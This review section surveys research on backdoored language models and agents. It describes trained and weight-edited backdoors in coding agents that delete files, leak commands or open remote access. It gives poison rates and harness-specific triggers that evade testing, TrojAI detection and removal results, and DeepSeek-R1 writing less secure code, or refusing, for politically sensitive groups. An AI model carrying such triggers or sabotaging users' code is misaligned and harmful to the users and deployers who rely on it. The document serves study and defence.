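Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) emphasises that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Lazarus researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals. Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Legitimate fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, while a Lazarus edit makes large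 changes to a few.

This comparison would probably be less useful against a backdoor trained into a model, since training also spreads its changes widely. Zeng and colleagues suggest that publishers digitally sign a record of a model's origin and later changes, but they warn that a signature does not show that the model is safe. An insider could tamper with the weights before the publisher signs.

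### Training a backdoor into a long-task agent

Syros and colleagues assumed an attacker with full control of fine-tuning. They trained backdoors into two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested them on coding tasks that take many steps. One payload deleted the agent's working files, another leaked the user's commands, and a third gave the attacker remote access to the machine. An attack counted as successful only if the payload ran in the harness and had its intended effect, a stricter standard than in the Lazarus tests.

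The training set had about 2,400 clean task records. Adding about 600 poisoned records, which the researchers call a 25% poison rate, gave attack success rates of 85.9% to 100% on tasks like those in training. But on five unfamiliar software projects where the researchers had inserted the trigger, average rates were 32.7% to 63.4%. With about 1,200 poisoned records, those averages rose to between 84.1% and 94.8%. At poison rates of 10% or less, the researchers tested only the leaking payload, and it never worked on the unfamiliar projects.

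The attack therefore seems to need hundreds of poisoned examples, not a few dozen, like the hidden tool use in *SilentCall*. But Syros and colleagues kept the amount of clean data roughly fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data.

An attacker might struggle to hide this poison in a public dataset, because the poisoned records made up a large part of the data and contained written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, attack success on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A developer who read the dataset, or a user who monitored the finished model's reasoning, would have a good chance of noticing the attack. But Syros and colleagues think attackers may be able to train models to act on a trigger without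 mentioning it.

Fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary coding. The researchers then ran a short round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on 100 to 200 coding tasks. The next table shows average scores on two coding tests, with and without the runs that exceeded the time limit, and the attack success rate for the leaking payload. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | Without timeouts | SWE-bench Verified | Without timeouts | Attack success |
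|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 31.0 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 51.8 | – |
| 4 billion | Backdoored by fine-tuning | 24.1 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 49.7 | 94.8 |
| 4 billion | After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 58.4 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion | Original | 40.9 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 59.2 | – |
| 9 billion | Backdoored by fine-tuning | 35.8 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 56.9 | 84.1 |
| 9 billion | After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 | 57.9 | 83.8 |

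The smaller model recovered most of its loss on one test and beat the original on the other, while the backdoor stayed in place. The larger model recovered only if timeouts are excluded. With timeouts included, its score on SWE-bench Verified was still seven points below the original's, and a user would notice an agent that often ran out of time.

Syros and colleagues suggest that victims have a reason to adopt a tampered model if it outperforms the original. But the original had not received the extra reinforcement learning, which might have improved it just as much. The table also doesn't show how much of the earlier drop came from the backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points.

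The backdoor's survival is consistent with the earlier experiments in which the payload had no effect on the clean reward. But the training lasted only 12 or 22 steps, and the attacker chose it to repair the model. The backdoor might not survive if a developer downloaded the checkpoint and trained it for much longer. It is also unclear whether a Lazarus edit would survive a user's own fine-tuning or compression, since the main experiments tested the edited models without further changes.

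### The effect of the harness

The attacker usually cannot know which harness a victim will run. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoors on sessions from Claude Code and also tested them in two other harnesses, Pi and Codex. The smaller model's average attack success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. For the larger model, the rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. The researchers attribute the lower rates in Codex to its different command format.

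Lazarus's success also depended on the harness. One edit to Qwen, fitted to several formats at once, produced the right payload in 74.8% and 26.2% of tests for two harnesses in its training data, and in 40.0% for one outside that data. These figures are again based on predictions on recorded sessions.

An attacker can also restrict a backdoor to one harness on purpose. Syros and colleagues made theirs depend on a tool that only the target harness had. When the tool was available, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger one, and it never succeeded when the tool was missing. A company that tests a model in a simplified harness and deploys it in another could therefore miss the backdoor, even if its tests included the trigger.

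### Permissions and harm per activation

The harm a payload can do depends on what the agent can access. Zeng and colleagues note that two popular open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, give the agent access to a command line, the network and stored credentials by default. A successful payload in either program would give the attacker roughly the same access as logging in as the user.

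According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Zeng and colleagues add that users should log what agents do. These measures can work even if nobody finds the backdoor, but how much each one helps depends on the payload.

A disposable sandbox would limit the file-deleting payload to the copy of the project inside it, and a user with a backup might lose only an hour's work. A sandbox that held real passwords and could reach any internet address would do less against the leaking payload. Blocking unknown addresses would help against that payload and would also stop a command that downloads the attacker's program. But coding agents often have to download software, so many users will want to leave some access open.

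Human approval works only if the person recognises the harmful command, and a busy user might well approve a download during a software set-up like those in Hu and colleagues' tests. Some users also leave agents running unattended for hours. For any one session, the chance of harm is approximately

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{trigger})\times P(\text{payload}\mid\text{trigger})\times P(\text{controls fail}\mid\text{payload})$$

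If the smaller model meets the trigger in Codex, where the payload succeeds 37.3% of the time, and the user would stop the payload nine times out of ten, the chance of harm is about 3.7% per session. After 20 such sessions, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 53% if the sessions were independent. The nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration. Syros and colleagues excluded sessions with human intervention, and the recorded sessions in the Lazarus tests can't be used to measure how often a person or a sandbox would stop the payload.

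Restricting a coding agent's permissions does little to stop it from hiding flaws in the code it writes, because it needs permission to write code. A sandbox does not stop a developer from later copying that code into a product. Malicious actions by the agent can cause damage faster than malicious code, but they may be easier to contain.

The first term in the formula, the chance that the trigger appears, is also uncertain. Syros and colleagues themselves put the trigger into the test projects. For one version of the attack, Zeng and colleagues chose a trigger text that already appeared in about half of their agent sessions. Anyone who used a model with such a common trigger would probably soon discover the backdoor.

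### Simpler ways in

An intruder who can alter a company's model files may be able to install ordinary malware there too. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Attackers already have simpler ways to abuse coding agents, without changing a model. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a fake extension that gave an attacker lasting remote access to the victim's computer. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden instructions that can make an agent fetch sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

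The security firm StepSecurity analysed a June 2026 attack in which someone used a contributor's account to add files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories. The files ran code when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. In Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, Microsoft says it restored them after a review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content.

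These methods are probably the better choice for most attackers, since they work with whatever model the victim already uses. A tampered model makes more sense for an attacker who has no access to the victim's systems, because he can upload it to a public site and wait for someone to download it. He could upload a malicious software package instead, but security tools can examine its code much more easily than they can interpret a model's weights. A filter that looks for hidden instructions may also miss a backdoor, because the text that triggers it can be harmless.

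An insider at a large developer might gain even more from a tampered model, because a single change could reach every customer who runs it. A developer that hosts the model can replace the weights once it discovers the change, but if customers have downloaded the weights, it has to persuade each of them to delete their copies.

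## Trials of detection and removal

Anyone checking a downloaded model for a backdoor has to start from the finished network. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme behind LavaWorld and its companion environments, tested detectors that work this way on thousands of models. The models included both reinforcement learning agents and language models, so the results are useful for comparing the two fields.

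### How TrojAI scored detectors

Reese and colleagues report that the programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Research teams wrote detectors, programs that took a model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor. In each round, the evaluators published some labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept others secret. The evaluators ran the detectors on the secret models, using machines cut off from the internet, so nobody could study those models by hand. Most rounds had a second secret set, to catch teams that had tuned a detector to the test models by submitting it repeatedly.

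At first the main score was cross-entropy:

$$\text{CE}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if model $i$ has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the detector's probability. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. A confident wrong answer raises the score sharply, so teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities. In one round, the detector with the lowest cross-entropy gave only probabilities of 0 or 0.92, although another detector from the same team was better at separating clean models from backdoored ones.

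The programme later switched to AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC isn't tied to a particular alarm threshold, so a high value doesn't guarantee few false alarms at the threshold a user picks.

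### Scores for agents and language models

The next table gives the results for agents and language models. The last column covers only detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5.

| Models | Test models | Best AUC | Average AUC of detectors that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld agents | 238 | 1.00 | – |
| Randomized LavaWorld agents | 296 | 1.00 | 0.989 (19 detectors) |
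| Colorful Memory agents | 48 | at least 0.98 | 0.947 (17 detectors) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium agents | 80 | at least 0.99 | 0.950 (8 detectors) |
| Language models, payload with fixed wording | 12 | 1.00 | – |
| Language models, payload without fixed wording | 136 | below 0.6 | none passed |

The cut-off removed every poor detector, which inflates the averages for agents. Comparing the best scores is fairer, and the gap between agents and language models is still wide. In the larger language-model round, no detector did much better than chance. Cross-entropy in that round was above 1.0, so the detectors would have scored better by giving every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor.

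The perfect score in the other language-model round is weak evidence, because the test set had only 12 models. A detector that misjudged one model in five would still get all 12 right about 7% of the time. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Each paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response, and the models had seen these phrases so often in fine-tuning that they would complete the trigger when given its first word.

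For the later round, the evaluators kept fixed trigger phrases but changed the payload. In one version, the model answered the question correctly and then went on to advertise an invented product, in different words each time. A detector that looks for one memorised response would not find one in such a model. This is probably the main reason the scores fell so sharply, though the two rounds differed in other ways.

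Agents were harder to judge than an AUC near 1 suggests. In Colorful Memory, the selected detectors were right 84.6% of the time about agents that always obeyed the trigger and 89.5% of the time about the others. These two groups are probably just the backdoored agents and the clean ones, because each contained exactly half of the 48 agents and the researchers had kept only backdoored agents with a 100% attack success rate. If so, the selected detectors missed about 15% of the backdoors and raised a false alarm on about 11% of the clean agents, and the difference does not support Reese and colleagues' conclusion that a higher attack success rate makes a backdoor harder to detect. One agent fooled 12 of the 17 detectors.

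### Reading the weights

Weight analysis, one of the two methods that dominated the programme, looks for a backdoor without running the model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in California summarised each layer's weights by their smallest and largest values, their average, their spread and their singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on summaries from many models known to be clean or backdoored. To check a new model, the team computes the same summaries and runs the classifier on them.

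This method reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld agents and took about ten minutes for the whole set. It works without guessing the trigger or the payload, but it requires a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

Another team compared individual weights instead of summaries. Neurons in a hidden layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so the weight in a given position can have a different role in two networks. Sorting each layer's weights by size partly solves this problem. On image classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one type of network and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. When the networks had all started from the same public model, the positions still matched, so sorting only discarded information, and the AUC for one type fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

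Weight analysis gets weaker as models grow. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably. In a large network, many tiny changes can have the same combined effect and be hidden by ordinary variation in the weights. A larger model also has more weights, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which of them matter.

TrojAI published 238 LavaWorld agents for training, but only 12 and 11 language models for the two detection rounds. A language model from the smaller round takes up about 40,000 times as much storage as a LavaWorld agent. Size may also have made detection harder among the agents. The AUC of the method that compares individual weights fell from 1.00 on LavaWorld agents to 0.89 on Randomized LavaWorld agents, which were about 200 times larger. The task and the trigger also changed, so size may not be the whole cause.

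### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected payload and searches for an input that would cause it. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, works roughly like this:

1. Choose one label as the possible target, and collect some clean pictures of other things.
2. Lay the same faint pattern over every picture.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the probability of the target label.
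4. Adjust the pattern to raise that probability, with a penalty for covering more of the picture, and repeat until nearly all the pictures get the target label.
5. Do the same for every other label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor.

The recovered pattern also gives the user some evidence to look at, which weight analysis can't provide. But finding it requires a separate search for every label. A TrojAI team from Purdue University cut the time by 62% to 99% with a program that kept returning to the labels whose patterns were shrinking fastest. In object detection, where a picture contains many objects and the trigger may affect any of them, older scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

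Text is harder to search because a word changed slightly toward another word is no longer valid input for a normal model. Trying every phrase is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens gives about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue team, replaces the unknown word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts the weights gradually, then checks which words have the most weight. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on older text models without having to recover the exact trigger.

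For language models, the same group built BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt was. A backdoored model has been trained on its fixed response so often that the first token can be enough to produce the rest. The search therefore needs only as many starting points as there are tokens in the vocabulary. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 in its developers' tests on models with fixed payloads, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

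### Why methods moved poorly between domains

Each of these shortcuts depends on something particular to its domain. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being a compact patch, so a colour filter over the whole picture can defeat it. BAIT relies on fixed wording. Reese and colleagues found that moving a method from images to text, or from text to agents, took teams a lot of work even when the general idea stayed the same.

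Some detectors did not carry over even between rounds on the same task. One team's entry did well in the third image-classification round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Across several domains, accuracy also depended on training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A detector may therefore learn how one group of researchers trains models, in addition to anything it learns about backdoors.

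Kiourti and colleagues trained Atari agents to act at random when a patch appeared, and Neural Cleanse failed to detect the patch. The method searches for a pattern that pushes the network towards one particular output, and random behaviour has no such output.

A team from SRI International got better results with a method designed for agents. The team measured how much each number in an agent's view influenced its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In a clean agent, nearby lava counted against moving forward. In a backdoored agent, this effect was missing even without the trigger. A classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.98 in Randomized LavaWorld without any adjustment.

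The SRI team takes this as a sign that the method does not depend on a particular trigger or environment. The method did transfer to a new trigger, but the payload in both environments was to step into lava. The classifier may have learned to recognise agents that don't avoid lava. If so, it would be of little use against an unforeseen payload. A test on Colorful Memory without retraining would be more informative.

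### Weaknesses that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, and some may have come from real weaknesses in the models. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images stand on grass, it may label almost anything on grass a cow. Nobody planted this weakness, but an attacker could use it much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans", or "natural vulnerabilities" where they want to avoid suggesting intent. Trigger inversion can find one and report a backdoor in a clean model.

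In most of the early rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were each misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The highest count was 36 of 252, in a round on judging the sentiment of text. Three rounds had two or fewer such models.

These models are only candidates, since several detectors can make the same mistake about a model with no exploitable weakness. In one image round, the misjudged models tended to be those with the strongest adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on slightly distorted pictures to make it more robust. The programme did not test whether models with more natural weaknesses caused more false alarms.

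One study found an example of a natural weakness in a classifier of satellite pictures that was right 67% of the time overall. Its error rate on military facilities was sharply different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. The researchers searched many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the effect, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

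Scanners can reduce false alarms by comparing the recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If the pattern that makes a model label pictures of Alex as "Brian" mostly adds Brian's nose, it is probably a natural feature rather than a backdoor. The Purdue team's program Ex-Ray makes this comparison by checking which neurons the pattern affects, and it raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

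A buyer may want to reject a model with a serious weakness whether or not anyone planted it. Whether someone planted it matters more when she wants to accuse the supplier of sabotage. In agents, planted weaknesses are also hard to distinguish from accidental ones, as the Absent Supervisor game showed.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI generally tested detectors on backdoors that nearly always worked. In the language-model round with fixed payloads, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. An attacker may not need a success rate that high. If thousands of people use a coding agent, a payload that runs in one out of ten triggered sessions can still do a lot of harm.

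The programme's researchers therefore tried existing detectors on weaker backdoors that the evaluators had left out of the official rounds. For models that answer questions by picking out a passage of text, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of these backdoors scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where official ones had to exceed 0.75.

The results for language models were different. Four detectors scored perfectly on the official models, but on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, their scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely. Still, the pretraining backdoors of Hu and colleagues had success rates far below 95%, so a detector's perfect score on strong backdoors is weak evidence that it would find theirs.

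### Playing against a suspect agent

A defender who can run an agent in a simulator can also search for situations that make it fail. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) does this for backdoors triggered by an opponent's sequence of moves, like those in *BACKDOORL*. Of the eight earlier defences it compares, only three cover this kind of trigger, and all three require fine-tuning the agent. Plan2Cleanse needs neither the agent's weights nor a clean dataset.

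It treats the search as a planning problem in which the opponent tries to make the suspect agent do as badly as possible:

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\Big]$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the opponent's moves, and $r_t$ is the suspect agent's reward. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. It builds a tree of possible move sequences, simulates where they lead, and spends more time on branches where the agent does badly. Because a simulated robot's moves are continuous, the program divides them into regions around the moves it has already tried. It then replays promising sequences to check that they reliably cause failure.

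Chen and colleagues report a detection rate above 99% for a humanoid robot in a two-player contest. In simulated mobile-phone networks with a well-hidden trigger, their method raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. Once the method has found a trigger, it checks for similar moves during use and, when it detects them, plans a few steps ahead to choose a safer action for the agent. This raised the humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53%.

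The method counts any sequence that makes the agent do badly as a trigger, so the defender doesn't have to know the payload. But a clean agent may also play badly against some opponents, and a strong search might find one and lead to a false report of a backdoor. The defender would at least learn of a real weakness. The defender also needs a simulator reasonably close to the real task, though the planning looks only a few steps ahead and Chen and colleagues expect it to tolerate moderate errors.

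### Removing a backdoor

Removal is easier when the defender has found the trigger. In tests on older text models, a Purdue method recovered triggers and used them to train the backdoor out, cutting the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Knowing the trigger also lets the defender detect when the backdoor becomes active. Researchers in TrojAI recorded language models' internal activations on clean and triggered prompts and calculated the average difference. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto this difference separated active backdoors from normal behaviour with an average AUC of 0.935, using the best layer of each model. The method works only if the defender already has triggered prompts.

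TrojAI's removal trials covered the harder case, in which a team received a model without knowing whether it had a backdoor. The score, called fidelity, combines the drop in the attack success rate (ASR) with the share of ordinary ability that remains:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

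For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1. In the image trial, the best method described scored at least 0.94. It compared the network's internal signals on each new picture with those on 300 reference pictures, and corrected the new signals if they looked wrong. It learned to do this from 288 networks, half of them backdoored.

In the language-model trial, the best score on the leaderboard was 0.52, only modestly above the average of about 0.43 that a program that changed nothing would get. Such a program would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each model with a backdoor, and the published averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean and 12 had backdoors. After the leading team's treatment, the backdoors still worked 66% of the time, compared with roughly 80% beforehand, a figure inferred from the scores. Another team reduced the rate to 40.5%, but its models then answered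 only 25% of questions correctly on a standard four-option multiple-choice test, the same as guessing.

Model size also matters for Selective Amnesia, a method that worked on image classifiers and older text models. It trains a suspect model on random labels until the model forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the ordinary task with a small set of correct examples. A few pictures are enough to retrain a sign classifier, but a general-purpose language model would have to relearn much of what it gained in pretraining, which is the expensive part of training.

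Newer methods for language models are designed to remove less. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, describes three of them and links each to its own research paper, two from October 2026 and one from March.

One of the October papers tests a way to remove backdoors from adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model almost unchanged. The researchers look for directions in the adapter's weights that carry the backdoor's influence and remove them without retraining. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and the models kept most of what they had learned in fine-tuning.

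The other October method works during fine-tuning. Developers add several specialised blocks to the network and steer any malicious behaviour into one of them. Before releasing the model, they switch that block off by setting a single control value to zero. Across four model families and three types of attack, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests. This could protect a developer who fine-tunes on a poisoned dataset, but not someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

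The March paper covers that second situation, where the user has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The researchers make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. They compare the resulting changes with those in control copies, and suppress the components that the planted backdoors share. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning then repairs the damage. The method worked against payloads that altered answers, caused needless refusals or put dangerous code into programs. It relies on the unknown backdoor using the same components as the planted ones. Backdoors made by fine-tuning may well do so, but an attacker who edits a few chosen neurons, as Zeng and colleagues did, might be able to avoid those components.

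A backdoor can also remain after its success rate falls below 10%. If the payload still runs one time in ten, a coding agent that meets its trigger once a day would probably run it within two weeks. TrojAI similarly concluded that a defender could not be sure a model was clean after treating it with the program's own methods.

### What makes language models harder to check

The number of possible inputs explains only part of the gap. A LavaWorld agent receives 147 integers from 0 to 10, which allows about $10^{153}$ combinations. A phrase of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{90}$. Prompts can run to thousands of tokens, so the full input space of a language model is far larger, but exhaustive search is impossible in both cases. Success depends on whether there is a signal to show that a search is getting closer to the trigger.

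In a grid world, a search can usually find the trigger. A small change in the input produces a measurable change in the agent's choice among three actions, and running another episode takes very little computation. With a language model, the search has to jump between separate words, each trial takes far more computation, and the payload might be any text. Abstract triggers are even harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor that responds to a topic, such as computer science, whatever words the user chooses, so no single phrase would reveal all of it.

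Defenders can also train example agents more easily than example language models. The programme trained 1,912 reinforcement learning agents for its rounds, but only 194 language models. The high scores on agents come largely from classifiers trained on many clean and backdoored agents with the same task and a similar payload. A customer worried about one unfamiliar agent starts without such a collection, though she could train her own if the agent's network is small.

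The most important difference is that bad behaviour is easier to recognise in a reinforcement learning agent than in a language model. An agent that walks into lava or loses a match has failed by the measure its designers chose, and Plan2Cleanse requires only that measure. A language model has no such single score, so a tester could see the payload without recognising it. An advertisement after a correct answer may look like clumsy writing, and a security flaw in a long program may look like an honest mistake.

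Coding agents fall somewhere in between. Deleting a user's files or sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong in nearly every task, and a program that monitors the agent's commands can check for such actions without knowing the trigger. A search like Plan2Cleanse could count them as failures and look for the situations that produce them. It would still have to find the file path, phrase or tool that acts as the trigger among all the environments in which people use these agents, and each attempt could require running a task for many minutes.

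## What deployed systems and official assessments show

Researchers planted all of the backdoors described so far. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously putting a backdoor into a language model or reinforcement learning agent that other people then used. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has seen no attacks using Lazarus, but Lazarus is only one way of planting a backdoor.

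### Attacks that resemble backdoors

Malicious code in a model file is easy to confuse with a backdoor in the model itself. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle format, can run code as soon as somebody loads the file. An attacker can hide an ordinary malicious program there, and people may well call it a backdoor because it gives the attacker a way into the machine, even if the network is clean. The program runs regardless of what the user later types, and a scanner can look for it without analysing the network. Formats that store only numbers remove this risk, but those numbers can still encode a backdoor.

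Planted web text can also sway a model's answers. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat a false claim that someone published for chatbots to repeat. Its weights stay the same, and the claim should disappear from its answers once the page drops out of the search results. If the page gets into a training corpus, it can change the model itself, as in Graf and colleagues' experiments with text favouring one company. That is poisoning, but it is a backdoor only if the effect depends on a trigger.

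In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a code repository, and the model follows them when it reads the text, even if the model has no backdoor.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Effect of going back to clean weights |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The model's weights, by training or editing | Removes it |
| Malicious code in a model file | The file that holds the weights | Removes it, unless the code has already infected the machine |
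| Planted web text, found by search | Pages the model may read | None |
| Prompt injection | Text the model reads during a task | None |

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

DeepSeek-R1 is a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the US security company CrowdStrike, found that the model wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

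The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. They told the model who the code was for, using 121 descriptions unrelated to the tasks, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination of task and description five times, for 30,250 prompts per model, and ran the downloaded weights directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's own app could affect the answers. Another language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

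In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. When the prompt presented the work as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Each description had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, about 48 were vulnerable. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce about two increases this large among the other 120 descriptions. The description also included a type of customer as well as a place, so the words "industrial control system" may account for some of the effect. The broader claim is more convincing because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for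 several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. But it published an exact rate for only one description.

In a follow-up test, researchers asked the model to build a complete web application for a Uyghur group. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. When the test was repeated, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

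The result most like a backdoor trigger was DeepSeek-R1's refusal to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Western models almost always agreed. DeepSeek-R1 often planned the task in detail in its written reasoning, then refused in one line. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must have come from the weights. Users can at least see a refusal, but they may never notice a security flaw.

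CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet that requirement. That training could have led the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general, and so to write worse code for them. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions a similar case, in which a model trained to give insecure coding advice later gave unsafe instructions in unrelated areas.

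The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more suspicious. The title of its 2025 brief, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*, raises the possibility of intent. The test results don't show whether the effect was intentional, because a deliberate backdoor and an accidental association could both produce the same rise in vulnerable code. The size of the rise, eight percentage points, is weak evidence either way. A saboteur would normally want a payload that worked more often, but a small increase is also easier to deny.

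Evidence about intent would have to come from DeepSeek's training data, internal messages or staff. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training could show when the effect first appeared. If it appeared during the political training, an accident would be more likely, though someone could have added poisoned examples at the same stage. The Absent Supervisor game raised the same problem of telling accident from intent in a simpler setting.

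A programmer working for a Uyghur organisation has good reason to avoid the model in either case. An outsider might also exploit the weakness without having planted it, as with the natural weaknesses TrojAI found in image classifiers.

OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies an earlier CrowdStrike experiment on DeepSeek as an AI incident because flawed code could cause harm if somebody deployed it. Official incident records therefore don't settle how large the threat is, since an entry like this is not evidence of an attacker or a victim.

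### How widely people use open-weight models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), published by the news site The Record, reported that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the investigation found Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading public site for open models.

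Many people use modified versions of these models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to a summary on longform.social. Chinese laboratories produced seven of the ten most downloaded models in November and December 2025.

The House investigation looked closely at three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives these figures:

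- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
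- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

These figures show how much damage a backdoor could do, not that any of the models has one. The damage would depend on what the model is used for. A backdoor in the model that writes Airbnb's summaries could mislead staff, while one in a coding tool might run commands on a programmer's computer. The Cursor case also shows that customers may not know which model they are using, which can make it hard to check where the model came from.

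Small publishers add another kind of exposure. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name, meaning somebody has changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Because the weights were changed on purpose, a difference from the original can't by itself reveal a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues also tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing the networks' internal signals in a chosen direction. A direction based on a published detection method worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger.

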